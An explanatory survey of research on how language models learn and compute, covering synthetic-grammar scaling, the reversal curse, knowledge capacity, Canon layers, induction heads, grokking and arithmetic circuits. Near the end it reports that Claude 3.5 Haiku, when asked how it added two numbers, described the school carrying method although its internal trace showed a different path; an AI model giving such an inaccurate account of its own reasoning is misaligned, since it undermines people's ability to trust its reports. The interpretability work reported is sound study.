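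Suppose each symbol can be rewritten in m = 4 ways, each producing s = 2 symbols, and there are L = 3 levels of rules. A sentence then has eight words and takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rewrites, so each root symbol can produce 4⁷ = 16,384 sentences. A deep network needs far fewer examples than that to learn to identify the root symbol. In 2024, Cagnetta, Wyart and others showed that the number it needs grows roughly as m^L for each root symbol, which is about 4³ = 64 here.

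The network needs fewer examples because of synonyms, the different rewrites of one symbol, which are all related to the root in the same way. Once the network has trained on enough examples to detect this, it can treat the synonyms as equivalent and repeat the process one level up. Each extra level weakens the statistical signal, so the number of examples needed grows with L.

Real sentences don't have such regular trees. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) relaxes the model by letting a symbol become either two or three others. A more direct test drops the invented grammar and keeps the reasoning about signals. In real text, the correlation between two words shrinks with their distance n, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D words, chance alone produces correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn only from words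 closer than about

n ≈ D^(1/(2β))

If the correlation between two words falls with the distance n between them as n^(−β), and the remaining uncertainty about the next word falls with context length n as n^(−γ), then the loss should fall with the amount of training data D as D^(−γ/(2β)). Researchers can measure both β and γ from the text without training a model.

Liu and Gore cite this theory, which Cagnetta and others published in 2026, as matching language models early in training but not later. So the idea that networks learn short-range structure first, and longer-range structure with more data, has some support from real text. The prediction uses only the two measured exponents, so the agreement doesn't show that language is built like the random hierarchy model.

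### Facts that a model can recite but not use

For Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They trained a network from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested it with the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but who had not appeared in any of the questions.

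It could recite the biographies almost perfectly. Whether it could answer the questions depended on how the biographies had been written:

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, same order of facts for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

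More training didn't help in the first case, and neither did a larger network. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the data.

Probes of the network's activations suggest why. When each person had one biography in a fixed order, a probe couldn't identify Anya's employer until just before the text named the company. The network had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birth date and the university, but a question supplies only the name. The network did better on birth dates, getting 33% right, which fits this explanation because they came straight after the name. When each biography came in five shuffled versions, the name was the only cue that worked in all of them, and a probe could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

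Rewording some people's biographies also helped the model answer questions about people whose biographies had only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the first group to celebrities, whom the internet describes in many ways, and the second to everyone else. Another remedy was to mix questions into the training text from the start, which gave 86.6% accuracy even with a single wording of each biography.

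The experiment is unusually well controlled, but its worst case is artificial. Real text seldom lists the same facts about everyone in the same order, so a language model is more likely to have this problem with obscure facts than with Lincoln's birthplace. Allen-Zhu and Li report that an outside group later confirmed their results on Llama-7B, a model trained on real text.

They recommended that developers use a language model to rewrite text before training on it. Nvidia has since done this on a large scale for Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text. In Part 4.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu (2025) cites Nvidia's own comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained on Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, against 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained on two other collections of web pages that were filtered but not reworded. This result agrees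 with the biography experiment but is a poor test of it, because the collections also differ in how they were filtered.

### Looking things up backwards

A network that stores facts under a person's name has trouble recovering the name from the facts. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave networks a list of facts and asked which person the facts described. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question included all six facts and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the training biographies put some facts before the name.

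Lukas Berglund and others found the same thing at about the same time and called it the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A" from that. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements, and also asked GPT-4 about celebrities. Given a celebrity, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The novel's sentences nearly always appear in the same order, whereas some web pages about a famous family start with the parent. This makes the novel a closer match for the invented biographies, and may be why GPT-4 did so much worse on it than on celebrities.

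The reversal curse is probably the clearest case in the series of a result that carried over. Two groups found it independently, in several families of models and with both invented and real facts. But Allen-Zhu and Li overstate it when they write that models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their own experiments show that inverse search works if the training text contains the facts in reverse order. GPT-4 could also find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting 1 and reciting the verse with that number. The failure is therefore specific to facts that a model has seen in only one direction and must retrieve in a single step.

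The networks had similar trouble when they had to use a fact without stating it first. They could give everyone's birth month, but after training on 10,000 examples they correctly classified the month as even or odd only 76% of the time (guessing gives 50%). When they stated the month first, they scored 94%. They did little better than chance at ranking 100 college majors by an invented score, even after 2.5 million examples.

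GPT-4 had the same weakness. It could state people's birth dates 99% of the time, but when asked which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. The invented data allow a stronger conclusion, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such comparisons were in GPT-4's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated some of their examples with GPT-4 and Llama-3 in May 2024, and both still failed. Both models are now old, and newer ones often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which is the remedy that worked in the experiment.

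### Two bits per parameter

Because the biographies are random, one can calculate how much information they contain. Anya's birth date is one of 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possibilities, so it carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Her birth city is one of 200, her university one of 300, her major one of 100 and her employer one of 263, and together these add about 31 bits. The city where she works follows from her employer and adds nothing. Her name adds roughly ten more bits, for a total of a little under 60. The biographies of 100,000 people therefore contain about 6 million bits.

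In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of people and the size of the network to measure how much knowledge a network can hold. They put the limit at 2 bits per parameter, and it stayed the same when they stored each parameter in 8 bits. By this measure, a network with 3 million parameters could hold all 100,000 biographies. The network that failed to answer questions about them had about 40 times as many parameters. It had plenty of room for the facts but had stored them in a form it couldn't use to answer the questions.

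The same rule implies that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses the link between size and knowledge to estimate how large closed commercial models are, cites a less optimistic estimate. Lu and others calculated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes.

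*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, from a 2025 study by John Morris and others. They trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from, so the models could learn them only by memorising. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a network may need extra capacity to link facts to names for later retrieval. Together they suggest that a small transformer's capacity is a few bits per parameter and grows in proportion to its size.

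The law's figure of two bits per parameter depends on the network's design and how long it trains. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu showed each biography to the networks only 100 times, because longer training makes different designs look alike. With this shorter training, networks that replace attention with a less computationally demanding kind of memory stored about 40% more than transformers. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could acquire only a tenth as much as ordinary ones. Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts, and many facts on the internet appear far fewer than 100 times. Two bits per parameter is therefore closer to an upper limit for a well-trained transformer than to an estimate of what a commercial model stores.

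### Following a chain of arrows

Part 4 of the series uses invented text to choose between network designs. Its main test of reasoning is a task called Depo. The text lists pairs of names, each meaning that one points to the other, and the pairs form a single loop in scrambled order. For example:

B→E, C→A, A→D, E→C, D→B

The model then has to output the name that is k steps from a given one. For example, E is three steps from A, by way of D and B. The model must answer without writing down the names in between. In the easier version, the loop has up to 375 names and k goes up to 8. In the harder one, k goes up to 16 and each name is five to seven tokens long, so the model first has to identify where one name ends and the next begins.

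Standard transformers did badly. On the easier version, a model trained on up to eight steps scored near zero even on four. Allen-Zhu attributed part of the difficulty to how transformers move information between neighbouring tokens. They can do this only through attention, an elaborate mechanism that searches the whole text. To learn that A points to D, the model has to use attention just to pass A's identity one place along. In Part 1, networks that only averaged over recent tokens had learned the invented grammars better than the original GPT-2 design, which hinted that a simpler mechanism might be enough.

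A Canon layer, named after the musical form, does this kind of mixing directly. It adds to each token's activations a weighted sum of its own and those of the three tokens before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of activations at position t, each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose one entry is 2 at the current token and 1, 0 and 4 at the previous three, most recent first, and the corresponding weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The new value is 2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 3.1. The full design inserts such a layer at four points in every transformer block and increases the number of parameters by less than 0.5%.

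With Canon layers, the model answered more than half of the eight-step questions correctly. On the harder version, where the standard transformer failed completely, it reached high accuracy at 16 steps. Allen-Zhu describes this as a two- to fourfold gain in reasoning depth. The layers also helped with the other invented tasks, but less; knowledge capacity, for instance, rose by 10% to 15%.

Passing information to the next token saves about one layer of attention, which is too little to explain such a gain. Two experiments suggest Canon layers mainly make training faster. Putting them only in the first block gave a small fraction of the benefit. In some cases, models with and without them learned one-step questions equally quickly, but those with them learned longer chains much sooner. Networks seem to learn one step, then two, then three, and to keep adjusting their early layers as the questions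 get harder. Allen-Zhu argues that Canon layers help these adjustments reach earlier tokens. He also says a standard transformer could catch up with unlimited training, so the gain is in efficiency and not in what the network can represent.

He then added Canon layers to three "linear" models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size and so need less computation on long texts. The simplest, gated linear attention (GLA), went from one step to four. It now roughly matched two more elaborate designs, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, which already had some built-in mixing of neighbouring tokens. All three still reached only a quarter to a half of the depth of a transformer with Canon layers. Their memory could easily hold the whole text, but they made small errors in storing and retrieving it, which added up with each step.

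### From invented text to the web

Canon layers gave a standard transformer no clear advantage at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of web text. The gain may have been an artifact of the invented tasks, or the experiment may have been too noisy to detect it.

Part 4.2 repeats the comparison with 10 to 20 times as much text, all of it from Nemotron-CC. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. For transformers, the scores were:

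| Parameters / tokens | 13 benchmarks, standard | 13 benchmarks, Canon | MMLU, standard | MMLU, Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion / 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion / 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| 3 billion / 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| 8 billion / 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent. In every row, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average than the best run without them. One of the 13 benchmarks is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the standard model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens, which matters because a single run of that size costs roughly $100,000.

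The standard models were also competitive. The one with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's own model of the same size, trained on the same data. However, each comparison tests two changes together. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers and also cut position encoding, the signal attention uses to determine how far apart two tokens are, to a quarter of its usual extent, because Canon layers do some of the same work.

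This complicates the most striking result, which comes from a recall test where the model reads five birth years scattered through unrelated text and has to repeat one of them. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. But the complete prompt could be slightly longer than any text the models had trained on, and reducing the position signal is known to help models handle such prompts. So some of the improvement may have little to do with mixing neighbouring tokens.

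The predictions about linear models mostly held. With Canon layers, an improved GLA came within 0.3 points of an improved Gated DeltaNet on the 13 benchmarks at every size, and their training losses were almost identical, though Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. Linear models were also much worse than transformers at recall, as the invented tasks had suggested. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters found the right birth year 68.2% of the time, while both transformers scored above 97%. The ordinary benchmarks did not reveal this weakness, since several linear models averaged higher than the transformers.

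One prediction failed for Mamba2 at 1.3 billion parameters. Part 4.1 had concluded that adding Canon layers never hurts, but they lowered the model's MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1. The gap lasted throughout the second half of training, so it wasn't a chance dip at the end.

The large gain in reasoning depth remains untested on real text. On the question about Ann and Bob, guessing among the three birth years gives 33% accuracy. Nearly all the models scored close to that, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%. If models can barely take two steps, nobody can measure whether Canon layers let them take four times as many.

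Allen-Zhu blames the experiments on real text and concludes that invented text is the better guide for comparing designs. He has a point, because the benefit of Canon layers did appear once the models had more and better text, although he can't say whether the quantity or the quality made the difference. But if failures on real text are blamed on the experiments, they can't count against the prediction. The invented tasks also supply plenty of practice at every number of steps, which web text doesn't. A design that learns quickly from ideal data might have no advantage when such practice is rare. Adding multi-step examples to ordinary training text, as Allen-Zhu recommends to developers, would be a fairer test.

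### How universal are the laws?

A universal law of language models should hold across designs, data and laboratories. The reversal curse comes closest to meeting this standard, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024. The two-bit capacity varies between designs even within Allen-Zhu's experiments. For Canon layers, the same person devised the tasks, proposed the design and ran the test on real data. Allen-Zhu has published the code and results for all 64 models, and the trained weights of 16 of them, so others can check the work. Others have also written code for Canon layers, such as Forgather's *LlamaCanon*, but an implementation alone doesn't show whether the gains can be reproduced.

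The evidence also comes from mostly small models. Most of the networks trained on invented text had fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest model in Part 4.2 had 8 billion. Allen-Zhu reports that two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, have since added short convolutions, the type of operation that a Canon layer performs. Their developers evidently thought that mixing neighbouring tokens was worthwhile. But they placed the convolutions differently from the full Canon design, and Mamba2 and an earlier transformer called Primer had used such convolutions in some positions before Canon layers were introduced. Without a version of Inkling or Marin that omits the convolutions, we can't tell how much they help at that size.

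## Do circuits found in tiny networks turn up in large language models?

Researchers understand a few circuits in tiny networks almost completely, and they have looked for two of them in language models. One completes repeated patterns in text, and the other adds numbers by treating them as positions on a clock face. The pattern-completing circuit appears in nearly every language model that researchers have checked, although it explains less of what those models can do than its discoverers suggested. Language models also contain recognisable parts of the addition circuit, mixed with shortcuts.

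### Completing a repeated pattern

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, the key, at each position so far. If sⱼ is the dot product of the query with the key at position j, that position gets the weight

Aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

The head then collects information from every position in proportion to these weights and adds it to the activations at the current token. A head "attends to" a position if it gives that position a high weight.

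Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers of attention and no neurons. In the two-layer models they found attention heads that complete repeated patterns, which they named induction heads. For example, after the text "a b c a b", "c" is a reasonable guess for the next token because it followed the earlier "b".

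The circuit needs two steps. First, a head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, and adds a record of that earlier token to the current one's activations. Second, an induction head in the next layer compares the current token, "b", with these records:

| Position | Token | Record added by the first head | Matches the current "b"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | no |
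| 2 | b | comes after a | no |
| 3 | c | comes after b | yes |
| 4 | a | comes after c | no |
| 5 | b | comes after a | no |

Only position 3 matches. If its score is 5 and the other four scores are 0, it gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. The induction head then copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "c".

A one-layer model can't do this, because in the first layer the key for "c" doesn't yet contain information about the token before it. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied copied more crudely, by making tokens from earlier in the text more likely regardless of what had come before them.

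The rule works for any tokens, even ones that don't normally occur together. To test this, the researchers gave a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, so they were not relying on which tokens usually follow each other.

### Evidence from larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its input without changing its weights. The researchers measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

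"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Nobody could yet read the induction circuit directly from the weights of a model with neurons, so the paper identified induction heads by their behaviour. When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict it.

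In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the training loss showed a visible bump, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. These changes may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which could produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once.

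Two experiments tested the connection more directly. In one, the researchers mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

k′ⱼ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own σ between 0 and 1. This does the first head's job, so a single layer should be enough. Canon layers later used a similar kind of mixing. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In the other experiment, the researchers removed heads from trained models. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

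| Evidence | Type | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | All sizes, apart from one-layer models |
| Making the heads easier to form brings in-context learning forward | Causal, but indirect | Clearest in small models |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small models only |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | A few examples | Up to 13 billion parameters |

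The examples in the last row made the proposal more plausible. One head in the largest model copied random sequences and also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in several languages. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that, for the largest models, their argument rested on correlation and on measurements that changed smoothly from small models to large ones.

Later experiments removed induction heads from larger models and confirmed their role in literal copying. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally had a 0.98 probability of following one list item with the next. Removing 50 induction heads cut this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences that they had to predict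 from patterns earlier in the input. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse.

The timing also follows a simple rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before the heads appear is about

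N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. No induction heads formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short texts contain too few repeated pairs.

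### Heads that represent the task

A model can't complete every prompt by copying text from it. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which doesn't appear in the prompt. This is few-shot learning, the other common meaning of in-context learning. Some researchers model it as regression on the examples.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found attention heads whose combined output represents the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this output to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Some, but not all, of the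 heads they found in the open model GPT-J were also induction heads.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It ranked the heads in each model by their induction and function-vector scores and took the top 2% from each ranking. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. But heads at the top of one list usually scored well on the other measure too, so removing the strongest induction heads also removed some function-vector ability.

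Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

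This explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who had measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the difference in loss comes from repeated names and phrases, which a model can predict well by copying. Olsson and colleagues had defined their term clearly, but others used the same term for a different ability, which made it easy to apply their conclusion to both.

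*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning and induction heads mattered more for the loss difference. One model was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, even for few-shot learning, so a head's importance depends partly on how the model is built as well as on its size.

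Larger models also have a less literal kind of induction head. In tests on four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found heads that attend to the end of a whole word or name and copy its meaning. Removing these heads damaged translation but left verbatim copying largely intact. When 32 token-copying heads were removed from Llama-3-8B instead, and the model was asked to copy a short Python loop, it wrote a one-line version with the same function. Results for the oldest model, Pythia-6.9B, were less clear.

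### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during training. Induction heads appeared in the Pythia models after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Perhaps a model has to learn to copy before it can learn the more abstract mechanism.

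*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by discouraging a model from learning to copy. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by completing a repeated pair. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normal model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from the choice of tokens.

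The model that could barely copy still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, it averaged 19.5% at the end of training, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, and the normal model scored 15.1%. It also began to improve at about the same time as the normal model, without the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had seen.

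This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require the sudden appearance of many induction heads. It doesn't show that few-shot learning can happen without any, since one strong head remained. The scores were also low, and the main results came from a single training run, although a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Strengthening induction heads, the opposite intervention, supports the same conclusion. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) added short copied sequences to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This made induction heads more active but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most harm to models trained only on natural text, which suggests that the extra activity was largely redundant. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that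 models with up to 8 billion parameters acquire in-context learning as several separate abilities that develop at different times.

Researchers understand the original induction circuit well enough to write it by hand. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) wrote one into an otherwise random model with 127 million parameters, using a few measurements from a trained model but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5 (lower is better), against 88.4 for models that started entirely at random. A model that started with the trained model's own weights and a new vocabulary reached 70.9. The advantage fades with longer training, because models that start at random soon form induction heads too.

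The researchers also found that the head that attends to the previous token relied on a constant signal from the first layer of neurons, a component the attention-only toy model doesn't have. When they set that layer's output to zero, the head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, the head worked normally. The two-step mechanism carries over, but a realistic network may need additional components to run it.

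### Learning the rule long after the examples

The second circuit came from a puzzle about training. In 2022 Alethea Power and others at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of clock arithmetic modulo 97. In one experiment, they showed a network half the entries in a division table. It got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million steps to do equally well on the other half. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

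In 2023 Neel Nanda and others worked out how a trained one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock, five hours after 9.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it uses the standard rules for adding angles:

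cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 9, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The angle-addition rules give a cosine of 0 − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5 and a sine of (−1 × −0.87) + 0 = 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer gets 1, but its neighbours get 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Using more circles helps. If each hour on a second circle is 150° instead of 30°, the scores become:

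| Answer | 30° circle | 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead of the right answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda's main network used five circles.

The researchers could also see why the network generalised late. It first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the rotation circuit while its accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only after weight decay had removed the memorised answers. A sudden improvement can therefore follow a long, gradual change inside the network.

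### A phase diagram for grokking

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Ziming Liu and others proposed a simpler explanation of when grokking occurs. Their toy model learns ordinary addition. It assigns each number i a trainable position Eᵢ, and a decoder network predicts the answer from the sum Eᵢ + Eⱼ alone.

Suppose the training data include 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. If the positions of 0 and 2 have the same total as two copies of the position of 1, the decoder can treat the two sums alike, and 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced. If the positions for 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 also have equal totals, 3 continues the same spacing. The model can then answer 1 + 3 without having seen it, provided it has seen 2 + 2, because the positions in both sums have the same total.

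The researchers summarised this pressure towards even spacing with an "effective loss", proportional to

Σ (Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ)² / Σ Eₖ²

where the upper sum covers training examples with the same answer, i + j = m + n. The lower sum prevents the model from reducing the loss just by shrinking all the positions to zero. With too few examples, the equations don't force even spacing. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory put the threshold at about 40% of all possible sums.

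They then varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and sorted the results into four phases:

| Phase | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Learned | Learned soon afterwards |
| Grokking | Learned | Learned much later |
| Memorization | Learned | Not learned |
| Confusion | Not learned | Not learned |

The phases depend on how quickly the decoder learns relative to how quickly the positions become evenly spaced. A decoder that learns too easily can memorise the examples before the spacing is even, and one that learns too poorly can't even fit them. Good representations form between these extremes. Grokking occurs in the phase next to memorisation, where the positions become evenly spaced, but slowly.

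The line between comprehension and grokking in this diagram depends on the researchers' decision to call a delay of more than 1,000 steps "grokking", so the diagram is less like a magnet's phase diagram than it looks. It does suggest that grokking is avoidable, since different training settings can remove the delay.

### The clock and the pizza

Even on modular addition, networks don't always learn the same circuit. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and others compared small networks that add modulo 59. Some used the rotation algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

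The points for 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). Their average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°, halfway between them. Doubling this gives 420°, the same angle as 60°, which is 2 o'clock again. The average of another pair with the same answer might lie at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

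The Pizza doesn't need to multiply cosines and sines, which is awkward to do with ordinary neurons. It works poorly when two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their average lies close to the centre. For 10 and 4, the average is exactly at the centre and gives no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

Gradually reducing how much attention could depend on the input made networks switch from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm. Changing the width could also change the algorithm, and some networks mixed the two. If such small changes can produce a different circuit, we should not expect a language model to contain an exact copy of either one.

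### How language models add

Language models rarely have to add modulo 113, but they often have to add ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a by its size, plus points on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

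A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle with period T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 fall on the same point, so a number's position on the circle gives its last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. These periods suit decimal numbers, whereas the spacings in the toy network had no such meaning.

In GPT-J, the layers of neurons numbered 14 to 18 combined the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 mostly turned that helix into an answer. At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix for a + b described the activations better than a general-purpose method with 27 dimensions. When the researchers replaced activations with the fitted helix, the model still tended to give the right answer. They concluded that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

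The helical representation of numbers is well supported, but the algorithm is less certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't show exactly how neurons turn the helices for the two numbers being added into the helix for their sum, and that step distinguishes the Clock algorithm from other methods. Many approximate rules could also produce a helix for the sum.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and others, 2024) found that four open models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-70B, do arithmetic by combining many simple rules. A small share of the neurons accounts for most of the models' performance on arithmetic. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180 or a number with a particular last digit. No neuron finds the answer alone, but more of them support the right answer than any other. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".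 They saw it from early in Pythia's training and found no sign that a single algorithm later replaced it.

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models doesn't explain the disagreement. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. The helix would describe how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics would describe how individual neurons use that representation. For example, a neuron that responds to a last digit could read it from the helix's circle with period T = 10, and one that responds to a range could use the number's size.

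In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar split in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path produces a rough estimate in the low nineties. Another computes the last digit using features that act like entries in a memorised table, here that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. Some of the same table-like features were active in other contexts that required a similar sum, such as predicting the year of a journal's volume.

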